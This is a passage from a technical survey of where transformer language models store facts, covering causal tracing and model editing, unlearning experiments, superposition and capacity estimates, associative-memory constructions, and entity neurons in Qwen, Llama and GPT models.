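In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind and gave the best reply to the negative result. They argue that localisation can guide editing, but that methods which rank components by their effect on the output tend to select the wrong ones. These methods may rank the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer above those that look it up.

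They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and the athletes from Google DeepMind's study of factual recall. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and noted where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. This gave feed-forward layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for those facts they first identified the components that act directly on the output, then the feed-forward layers that provide input to those components.

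They then fine-tuned only the selected weights, rewarding the desired change and penalising worse performance on other facts and ordinary text. The lookup, tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights. In one test, the models had to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the original sport, so lower is better. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching.

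| Weights that training could change | Original sport, trained prompt | Original sport, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

After training on the components chosen by attribution patching, the models never gave the original sport on the trained prompt, but they still picked it in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. This pattern is what we would expect if training had overridden the original fact without removing it. Training the lookup layers avoided the pattern, and training the whole model without localisation largely avoided it too.

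In another test, Guo and colleagues assigned 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. Every selection of weights they edited did about equally well on the trained prompt. In multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other selection. Editing the lookup layers also worked best on multiple-choice questions from CounterFact.

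To test relearning, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, edits to the whole model or to random components resisted relearning nearly as well as edits to the lookup layers. The test is therefore better evidence that causal tracing picked out poor places to edit than that the lookup layers are especially good ones. On CounterFact the test was uninformative, because the models regained no more than 7% accuracy whichever components had been edited.

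Probes showed more directly what the edits had left behind. After edits guided by output effects, probes on the early layers could still identify the athletes' real sport almost perfectly, although the models now named a different one. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of the old answer. That comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had used probes to choose those layers, but the multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem.

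The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the trained prompt, and Guo and colleagues also found that which selection they used hardly mattered on that prompt. The advantage of the lookup layers appeared in a new question format and after retraining. Guo and colleagues used one set of layers for a whole group of facts, so they did not show that tracing an individual fact helps in editing it.

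The failure of causal tracing here also doesn't count much against the layer view. In Gemma-7B, tracing mostly identified late feed-forward layers, whereas Meng and colleagues had used it to justify editing early and middle layers at the subject's name. The lookup layers are much closer to the ones they chose.

### Facts trained into known weights

Neither team knew where pretraining had put the facts. To avoid this problem, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the locations in advance in *LACUNA*. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on text about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group, while ordinary text could change all the eligible weights.

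They then applied three unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. One of them, AlphaEdit, builds on ROME and MEMIT. To see whether each method had changed the right weights, they calculated how often a random weight from the right set showed stronger signs of unlearning than a random weight from outside it. A method that chose weights at random would score 0.5. The best of the three, SimNPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model.

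SimNPO suppressed those addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the location of the correct weights and scored 0.915, even though SimNPO spread its changes almost evenly over weights that held the addresses and weights that did not. This is the clearest evidence that removal can succeed without targeting the weights that store the fact.

The correct location mattered more when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the removed addresses. They trained the models on data about other invented people, then prompted them repeatedly for the addresses. The oracle's models leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO did equally well for phone and driving licence numbers. The weights in this experiment were also scattered at random through the model, which doesn't match any of the three views of where ordinary facts are stored.

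Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted invented facts in known sets of parameters, but found less support for editing the parameters that store a fact. Their localisation score identified the right set with an accuracy of 0.981, where chance is 0.5. Yet removing a fact worked better in the set that held it for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. For 35 of the 36, removal worked better in LoRA, a set of small matrices added to the model's own weights. As in GPT-J, the result depended heavily on which parameters were edited, but very little on where the fact was stored. LoRA matrices may just be easier to train, whether or not they hold the fact.

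The best place to edit also depends on the training objective. Qian and colleagues selected two equally large sets of neuron output vectors to update, one for each of two closely related forgetting objectives. The sets shared about 14.3% of their combined vectors, so two sets of 100 would have only about 25 in common. Where a fact is stored can't depend on how someone later removes it, so these selections must partly reflect something other than storage.

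In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on updates restricted to chosen regions. They rejected the assumption that the location of the parameters in itself indicates how well the removal will work. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), however, intervening on causally located modules generally reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge more than intervening on random sets of the same size. The difference was clear for small and medium-sized sets but often faded for large ones. Causal localisation can thus find influential components, even if a component's influence is a poor guide to where knowledge is stored.

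Suppressing knowledge without removing it also seems to be common outside these artificial set-ups. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located weight vectors that encode concrete concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect during inference. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attack.

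### Interventions through unused pathways

An intervention can control an answer through a connection that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied this in activations rather than weights. They examined a method that searches the residual stream for a direction where swapping the value between two prompts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The swap can succeed because the direction combines two unrelated ones, one that distinguishes the prompts and one that steers the output.

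Their thought experiment concerns a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing weights, so nothing in the model can use it. The relevant part of the residual stream is (a, b), where a is this neuron's value (−1 for a man, +1 for a woman) and b controls the verb, which is plural when b is above zero. "The man" might give (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5), both followed by "is".

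Now suppose we swap only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two vectors differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the vector for "the man" gives (0, 0.5), so the model switches to "are". A researcher could conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

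Sutter and colleagues found a real case of the gender effect in Pythia-1b, with no artificial neuron. Their addition experiment is more worrying, because it tested a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. They looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that records whether to carry a one in a two-digit sum. They found a two-dimensional subspace that let them control the carry, changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they removed the subspace, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the subspace, but not proof, because the model could have compensated for the loss.

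Researchers described a related illusion in 2024, in which the steering direction is normally dormant. Others replied that an intervention through such a direction can still be faithful to the model. In the newer cases, the steering direction may be active in ordinary use, but the model lacks the link between it and the other direction.

The paper did not test weight edits or stored facts, but a rank-one edit has a similar structure. It responds to a direction that picks out the subject and adds a direction that promotes the new answer. It needs a layer where the subject is distinguishable and where the new output can still affect the model's answer. Many layers probably meet both conditions whether or not they hold the old fact, which would explain why edits to GPT-J worked at almost every layer.

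### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit establishes only one of the four senses of "stored here", namely that changing the component's activity can change the answer. Even then, it shows what the component can do after the edit, which may differ from what it did before. It does not show that anyone could have read the old fact from the component, because an edit can add "Paris" whether or not "Seattle" was there. It also does not show that training encoded the fact in those weights, as SimNPO's success with the invented email addresses shows.

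Further tests are needed to tell whether an edit has changed a fact wherever it comes up, and edits often fail when the tests use synonyms or reverse the statement. Adding other question formats, probes and retraining makes it harder for an edit to pass by only overriding the old answer. A good result still needs to be compared with edits of the same size elsewhere in the model and with training the whole model, which sometimes work nearly as well.

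The same applies to a spurious correlation. If editing layer 6 stops a model from repeating a stereotype, the stereotype may have been stored there, or it may still be stored in another layer whose output the edit now outweighs.

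## Whether a fact has neurons of its own

Even if one feed-forward layer is known to store the capital of Ireland, that fact could have a few neurons to itself or share every neuron in the layer with thousands of other facts. Researchers could delete the fact, or a stereotype stored in the same way, without damaging other facts only if it had its own neurons.

### More features than neurons

Superposition is the main reason to expect facts to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied very small networks that had to represent many features (properties that an input may or may not have) in a few dimensions. When features were often active together, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. The networks used superposition when features were rarely active, representing more features than they had dimensions, with some interference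 between them.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the current vector, with negative results set to zero. If only a is active, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If a and b are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The first coordinate responds to all three features, so it can't be labelled with just one.

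The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions makes room for far more features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that once features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm. If that also holds for facts, well-known facts should be easier to isolate than obscure ones.

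None of this matters if a layer has fewer things to store than neurons, so the next step is to estimate how many facts it can hold.

### Two bits per parameter

The best-known measurement comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They generated biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers knew exactly how much information they contained. Choosing among 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the facts about each person came to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

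Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies. They used each model's prediction error on the names and attributes to calculate the minimum amount of information its weights could contain. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wordings, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Model depth and width made little difference.

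Later estimates are of the same order. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models memorised random strings of tokens, which requires neither grammar nor looking up an attribute by name, so the figure is hard to convert into a number of facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also used random strings and reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter for small matrices added to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, returned to fact triples and searched for the smallest model that could memorise a given set perfectly. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, that model stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Extra computation does not seem to increase capacity. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*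 (2026) cites a finding that running the same layers several times leaves it unchanged.

A million facts, each with 1,024 possible answers, contain 10 million bits, so storing them at 2 bits per parameter takes 5 million parameters. In a model of width 768, a plain feed-forward neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, or 1,536 parameters. About 3,255 neurons are therefore enough, and each carries about 307 facts' worth of information on average. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates.

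| Bits per parameter | Source of the rate | Neurons for a million facts | Facts' worth per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 6,510 | 154 |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 3,255 | 307 |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues, random strings | 1,808 | 553 |

At 2 bits per parameter, BERT-base's feed-forward neurons could store about 11 million facts of 10 bits each. If each fact needed about four neurons that no other fact used, they could store only about 9,000 facts.

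The calculation's weakest assumption is that an average over whole models applies to feed-forward neurons alone. After 1,000 presentations, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored nearly 2 bits per parameter even without any feed-forward layers, so attention can store facts too. With 100 presentations, removing the feed-forward layers cut the rate by a factor of more than 1.5. The calculation also counts only the choice of answer, not whatever the model needs to recognise a million subjects.

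It also assumes that the answers are independent and equally likely. Real answers follow patterns, so they take less space to store. The official language of a Latin American country is usually Spanish, so a model can store that rule and a few exceptions. But these patterns can also become shortcuts that cause errors, as when a model stores only the rule and answers Spanish for Brazil.

Real layers may also hold far fewer facts than their maximum capacity. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the training text had seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times. Starting every useful passage with a special marker reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Web text contains a lot of junk, so neurons in a real model could hold many fewer than 307 facts' worth and still have no room for more.

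Some evidence from real models suggests that facts take up parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions that ranged from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models were not clearly better than older ones of the same size, although models have improved a lot at reasoning. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token. These results are consistent with a limit on how much knowledge each parameter can store, but they do not measure that limit in bits.

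Even a reliable rate would not show how the facts are arranged across neurons. "307 facts' worth" is an average, and a neuron could reach it by holding 307 whole facts about baseball players or by contributing a tiny amount to each of the million facts. The capacity figures do rule out every fact having neurons of its own in a model that is close to full.

### Building a layer that stores facts

One way to find out how sharing could work is to design a layer that does it. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. For each fact, they multiply the value vector by the transposed key vector, which gives a matrix that turns this key into this value. Then they add up the matrices for all the facts:

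W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

The three directions from the earlier example can serve as keys for Ireland, France and Italy, and also as values for Dublin, Paris and Rome. Summing the outer products of each value with its key gives a matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Multiplying this matrix by the key for Ireland gives (1.5, 0), which scores 1.5 for Dublin and −0.75 for each of the other capitals. The keys for France and Italy also give the correct capital the highest score. The matrix therefore stores three facts in four weights, none of which is specific to a single fact.

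Ablating this small memory can also mislead an experimenter. Setting the first row to zero makes the key for Ireland give (0, 0), so all three capitals tie. The keys for France and Italy still give the right capitals, but each lead over the runner-up falls from 2.25 to 1.125. An experimenter who looked only at the top answer would conclude that the first row stores the capital of Ireland and nothing else, although it supplied half the lead for the other two countries.

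If the keys had to be exactly perpendicular, a matrix of width 768 could store only 768 facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that with random, nearly perpendicular keys, the number of facts a matrix can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, which is 589,824 for this matrix. They proved a similar result for a feed-forward layer. They also showed that in a one-layer transformer, either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights can hold all the facts, provided there are enough of those weights. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results for models without feed-forward layers. In a simplified model that Nichani and colleagues analysed, the answer depends only on the relation early in training, so the model would name a capital before it had learned which country each capital belongs to.

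Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a recipe for a gated layer that needs no training at all. ("Hebbian" is an old name for memories that add up key-value products in this way.) The layer computes

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

which is the gated layer from before without the SiLU function. First, fill A and G with random numbers. Next, run every key k through them and record the resulting neuron activations, φ(k). Finally, set B to the sum of v φ(k)ᵀ over all the facts. For a query q, the output is then

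MLP(q) = Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(q))

so the layer returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key's activations match those of the query. The correct value gets a large weight, and the others add noise. When the keys and values point evenly in all directions, the score of the right answer leads that of any other by at least roughly

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the width and C a constant. For a fixed set of facts, quadrupling the number of neurons halves the noise. The lead stays positive as long as the number of parameters grows in line with F log F, and no method of storage can do better than that rate of growth. Keys or values that cluster together, as they do in real models, raise the cost.

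In such a layer, no neuron is dedicated to a single fact. Each neuron's input weights are random, and its output vector is a weighted sum of every answer the layer stores. Garcia and colleagues argue that giving each fact its own neurons would take more parameters, and that real models store too many facts per parameter to work that way.

The construction shows that a layer can work like this, but not that trained layers do. Layers trained by gradient descent needed 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the best version of the construction, so training must find a more efficient solution. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer is exactly equivalent to a memory of this kind, once its activations have been rescaled to remove correlations between neurons. But the proof works for any large and varied enough set of inputs, whether or not they involve facts, so it shows only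 that the layer can be rewritten in this form and gives no evidence about what the layer has learned.

If facts share all of a layer's neurons, the obvious way to edit them is to replace the whole layer. Garcia and colleagues tried this in a one-layer transformer that answered questions about book authors. They trained a new feed-forward layer on the revised facts and swapped it in without adjusting the rest of the model. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a measure that combines success on the edited facts, reworded prompts and the facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.550. Replacing the layer hardly worsened the model's predictions of other text.

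The set-up favoured swapping, because the researchers had trained the transformer around a frozen fact-storing layer and so knew where the facts were and had a complete list. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained model. In the same group's earlier paper, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and freeze part of the attention layer to make sure that the transformer read facts from the inserted layer and did not memorise them elsewhere. An ordinary transformer has no such restrictions, and its facts may well end up in several places.

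### Facts in the vector for a name

Both constructions treat the subject's vector as an arbitrary label and store the facts in the weights that process it. A model could also store the facts in the vector itself. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and let the models learn each subject's input vector, or embedding. Each vector became a sum of parts, one for each relation, and the feed-forward layer learned to select the part for the queried relation.

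To test this, the team froze a trained model and invented a new set of facts. They calculated new subject vectors that encoded the new answers, without changing the feed-forward layer. The model got a substantial share of the new facts right, which would be impossible if the feed-forward weights contained the old ones. In models too small to learn everything, 78% to 84% of the errors, compared with 0.37% expected by chance, were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving a person's employer when asked for their birthplace.

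The experiments by Basareh and colleagues support this account. They found that the number of facts a one-layer model can memorise grows exponentially with its width. Their largest set, 49,920 facts, needed only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. At the usual ratio of four neurons per dimension, that is a feed-forward layer of 76 neurons. But 4,617 parameters can hold at most 148,000 bits, even at 32 bits each, and 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible answers contain about 700,000. Most of the information must have been in the embedding table, which had a row for every entity and made up 99% of the model.

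Language models cannot store every fact this way, because most names span several tokens and have no embedding row of their own. The model has to build the vector for "Barack Obama" after reading both words. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors in five pretrained models by training probes to predict the answer from the vector at the last token of a name. For facts about people, the probes scored 0.44 on the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. This fits the idea that early layers enrich the subject's vector, in which case the feed-forward layers among them would still have to supply the facts.

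The input embedding of a surname's last token cannot identify most people, so a good part of the 0.44 score probably comes from general patterns, such as the link between surnames and nationalities. The researchers note that the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. They did not test whether the models use what the probes found.

### Signs of concentration

The constructions spread facts as evenly as possible, but trained models seem to be less even. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, compared 20 open models on 525 Wikipedia topics, with ten multiple-choice questions for each. For every topic, they found the neurons whose activations differed most between questions on that topic and questions on others. They then set those neurons to zero and computed

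specialisation = (accuracy on other topics − accuracy on the topic) / original accuracy

with both accuracies in the numerator measured after the change. If a model that originally got 80% right drops to 70% on other topics and to 54% on the chosen one, its score is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2.

Models that knew more had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 20 models. Among the Qwen1.5 models, the score rose from 0.019 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 at 14 billion. The score was higher for popular topics than for obscure ones, as expected under superposition. In OLMo-2-7B, specialisation appeared late in training, after the model had begun to answer the questions.

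Part of the correlation may come from the measure itself. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right, and a model that starts at 30% cannot lose enough accuracy to score much above zero. This does not explain why the smallest Qwen1.5 model scored only 0.019, since it got 61% right. The researchers also chose the neurons using the same questions they used to measure the damage, which could exaggerate the scores.

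The larger issue for the single-neuron view is that the study removed many neurons at once. Its scores are averages over runs that removed between 10% and 50% of the neurons in every layer after the fifth. Even a tenth of a layer is hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the topic was a whole Wikipedia article. The study therefore shows that knowledge about a topic is more concentrated in stronger models, but facts could still share many neurons within each concentrated region. It also skipped the early layers, roughly where the entity cells of Qwen2.5-7B are.

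Hong and colleagues then tried to show that concentration helps. They trained models further on text about ten popular topics and changed only some of the output vectors. In Qwen2-7B, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.77 when they trained the neurons that were most active on those topics. It was 0.73 when they trained all the neurons or all except the most active ones, and 0.71 when they trained a random selection. These differences favor their claim, but the reported spreads of 0.1 to 0.3 are much larger than the differences, and ten topics are too few to confirm it.

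### A feed-forward layer that sees one token

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron's input depends on all the preceding text, so nobody can list everything that activates it. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture to make such a list possible. In its models of up to 1 billion parameters, attention works as usual, but every feed-forward layer receives only the original embedding of the current token. A layer's output for "Dublin" is therefore the same in every sentence. This lets the researchers compute the outputs for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary once, store them in a table and look them up instead of running the feed-forward layers.

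They also grouped the tokens by the neurons they activate. The first layer produced recognisable clusters, including punctuation marks, personal names and places, and the clustering remained strong in later layers. Similar tokens share neurons, so changing the neurons behind "Dublin" in such a model would probably affect other place names more than unrelated words.

Jaiswal and colleagues report that these layers matter more for tasks that involve retrieving knowledge than for reasoning tasks. But a table with one entry per token cannot store everything that people call a fact. The entry for "Jordan" has to serve the basketball player, the country and every other Jordan, so attention must use the context to distinguish between them and add the information specific to the right one. The models also performed worse than conventional models of the same kind. The team made up most of the difference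 with a hybrid in which some of the feed-forward parameters receive context again, which suggests that ordinary feed-forward layers do something useful with combinations of tokens. That agrees with Google DeepMind's study of athletes, where the lookup depended on a first name and a surname together.

### Features as the unit of analysis

If neurons are shared, researchers need another unit to describe what a layer does. They could train networks whose neurons each have a single meaning, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports that this has proved difficult. More often, they leave the model as it is and train a second network to separate the meanings mixed together in its activations.

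A sparse autoencoder does this with a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few dictionary entries dᵢ with strengths fᵢ that are never negative. Training minimises

‖x − Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries or large strengths. With a, b and c from the first example as the dictionary, the autoencoder breaks the vector (0.5, 0.87) down into a and b, each with a strength of 1, where the simple dot products gave only half that. Researchers have used the method to break down the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into recognisable concepts. Because it can separate features that share neurons, it is also attractive for removing spurious ones.

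However, the dictionary may not match the features the model uses. Suppose it has room for a fourth entry that points along (0.5, 0.87). That entry alone, with a strength of 1, reproduces the vector, and the penalty drops from 2λ to λ. If a and b often occur together, training will favour the new entry, and a researcher may mistake a combination of two features for a single feature.

A sparse autoencoder describes what is active at one point in the model. It can show that "Ireland" and "capital" are both present, but not how the weights get from those to "Dublin". A transcoder is better suited to studying stored facts because it approximates the feed-forward layer itself. Each of its features has an input pattern and an output vector, as a neuron does, so a single feature could in principle be active for the capital of Ireland and promote "Dublin".

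In the example with a million facts and a width of 768, a transcoder with one feature per fact would need about 1.5 billion parameters to imitate a layer of 5 million. Transcoders of a practical size therefore have to leave out rare facts or use features that many facts share, such as a feature for a country or a relation. The work on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B also found that a larger dictionary is not always an improvement on the neurons.

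## Whether newer models with gated layers keep facts in the same place

Much of the older evidence comes from BERT and GPT models with plain feed-forward layers, while Llama, Qwen and most other recent models use gated ones. Newer models also differ in size, training data and attention design, and some of the largest split each feed-forward layer into many networks. Any of these changes could affect where facts are stored.

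### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models: five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models, and four LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

At the last token of the name, restoring early feed-forward outputs helped most in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, which is consistent with older work. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention outputs had a notably large effect. Gating can't explain this difference, since LLaMA and Qwen both have gated layers.

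The severing test, which restores a residual stream vector but keeps attention or feed-forward outputs from the noisy run, gave a different picture. To choose which layers to sever, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, a measure of how unevenly an effect is spread over L layers:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2L Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the effect of layer i. For four layers, G is 0 if their effects are equal and 0.75 if one layer has the whole effect, whether that effect is large or tiny. The coefficient therefore measures an effect's concentration across layers, not whether attention matters more than the feed-forward layers. In the two Qwen-based models, the effect of attention was concentrated in the fourth layer. The table shows how much of the restored vector's effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers with the most concentrated effects.

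| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route around a blocked attention layer. The two tests also measure different things. Restoring an attention output puts information about the name back into a noisy residual stream. Severing starts from a vector that may already contain that information. If it does, the model no longer needs attention to supply it, but still needs feed-forward layers to turn the name into facts about the subject. An early lookup in the feed-forward layers could produce both results.

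The researchers then ran a harsher knockout test, setting attention or feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They measured enrichment much as Geva and colleagues had, by comparing the model's 50 top tokens with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, but they also counted tokens that were only close in meaning. A separate language model scored closeness, with a threshold of 0.7, so "fight" would match "combat" (0.71) but "movie" would not match "cinema" (0.68). Knocking out early feed-forward layers sharply lowered the number of matching tokens in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while knocking out early attention did so in the two Qwen-based models.

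Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention layers. Their knockout experiment shows that these models need early attention to build up information about a subject, but the result would be the same if attention only gathered the parts of a name and feed-forward layers supplied the facts.

The team repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects to check whether multi-token names explained the stronger effect of early attention in the Qwen-based models. The effect was still stronger than in the GPT models, so joining a name's tokens can't be the whole explanation. But an attention head can also attend to its own position, so restoring its output may only bring back a clean copy of the name, which would not require any stored fact.

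Models within a family also vary more than the four main models suggest. In the knockout test, LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like the Qwen models. Restoring early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large, and the DeepSeek model based on Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared feed-forward width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these features explained the differences. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were built on, which suggests that the pattern forms before the further training that produced them.

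### Entity cells in the same family

The main evidence that Qwen models rely on early attention comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. When Choe and colleagues traced the other sizes, including 7B, they found that both early attention and early feed-forward layers contributed. This partly explains why the clearest entity cells, which are feed-forward neurons, come from Qwen2.5-7B.

The interventions also differ. Noise removes the name, so any component that helps bring it back will have a large effect. The entity-cell experiments leave the name intact and turn down one neuron that responds to it. If attention passes the name to a neuron and that neuron gives access to the facts, both experiments could succeed on the same model.

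*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* cites earlier findings that the first layers combine the pieces of a name into a single representation. This would have to happen before any neuron could respond specifically to Barack Obama at the token "Obama". The Obama neuron is in layer 2, after three attention layers have run, and the Dublin neuron is in layer 4.

The timing fits less well for other entities. In the paper's list, 172 of the 200 top cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 3. If attention's main effect in this model comes around the fourth layer, as it does in the 1.5B version (both have 28 layers), it would come too late to assemble the name for many of these cells. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would be to block early attention at the name and see whether the entity cell stays inactive.

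The evidence for entity cells is weaker in other model families. In the four non-Qwen models, the search found the same top cell in only 30% to 50% of attempts when an entity's name was misspelled, shortened to an acronym or written in another script. The cells in those models may often respond to a particular string instead of the entity.

### Bands in the middle layers

Another study looked for the feed-forward layers that matter most when a model produces a factual answer. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, used questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA that each model had answered correctly. They set the feed-forward outputs of seven neighbouring layers to zero and measured how far the logarithm of the answer's probability fell:

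Δ = log P(answer, full model) − log P(answer, seven layers removed)

The fall was largest at layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and gated feed-forward networks, yet the range of layers that works for one may be wrong for the other. In Qwen2.5-7B the peak was again at layers 12 to 18, but the effect was more spread out.

These results don't count against an early lookup, because the search excluded layers 0 to 7, where nearly all of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are. Ryu and colleagues left those layers out on the view that they mostly process language in general. The search was also coarse, since it moved four layers at a time (from layers 8–14 to 12–18 and so on) and did not separate the subject's name from the other tokens.

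Within the layers searched, removing feed-forward outputs lowered the log probability by 9.59, compared with 3.86 for removing attention. If these are natural logarithms, the probability fell by factors of roughly 15,000 and 47, respectively. Removing both lowered the log probability by 8.44, less than removing feed-forward outputs alone, so the two separate figures can't be read as shares of a total.

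The same ablation hardly affected function words such as "of". This is some evidence that the layers have a special role in factual answers, and that the large fall did not happen simply because the model had broken down. But function words are also much easier to predict from the surrounding text, and the study did not compare factual words with other words that were equally hard to predict.

Unusually high values of the signal were also more common for words in false claims than for other words in the same incorrect answers. In one example, the signal spiked when the model named Finland, instead of Estonia, as the Northern European country with the best results in an international school test. The layers that contribute most to a factual answer can therefore also contribute heavily to a wrong one.

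*ACE* likewise found that the layers contributing to an answer can differ between models. For the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", the important feed-forward activity was in deeper layers in Qwen3-8B than in GPT-J. This comparison uses a single prompt, and it concerns contributions to the output, which may come well after the model has looked up the subject.

### What gating changes

A gated neuron multiplies a gate value by an up value, so it can respond to a combination of two conditions. The sign of the up value usually decides whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector (its down weights). Suppose a neuron's gate weights detect that a capital city should come next, its up weights detect Ireland, and its output vector points towards "Dublin". The neuron would strongly promote "Dublin" only when both conditions held. Someone who examined only its gate weights would mistake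 it for a neuron about capitals in general.

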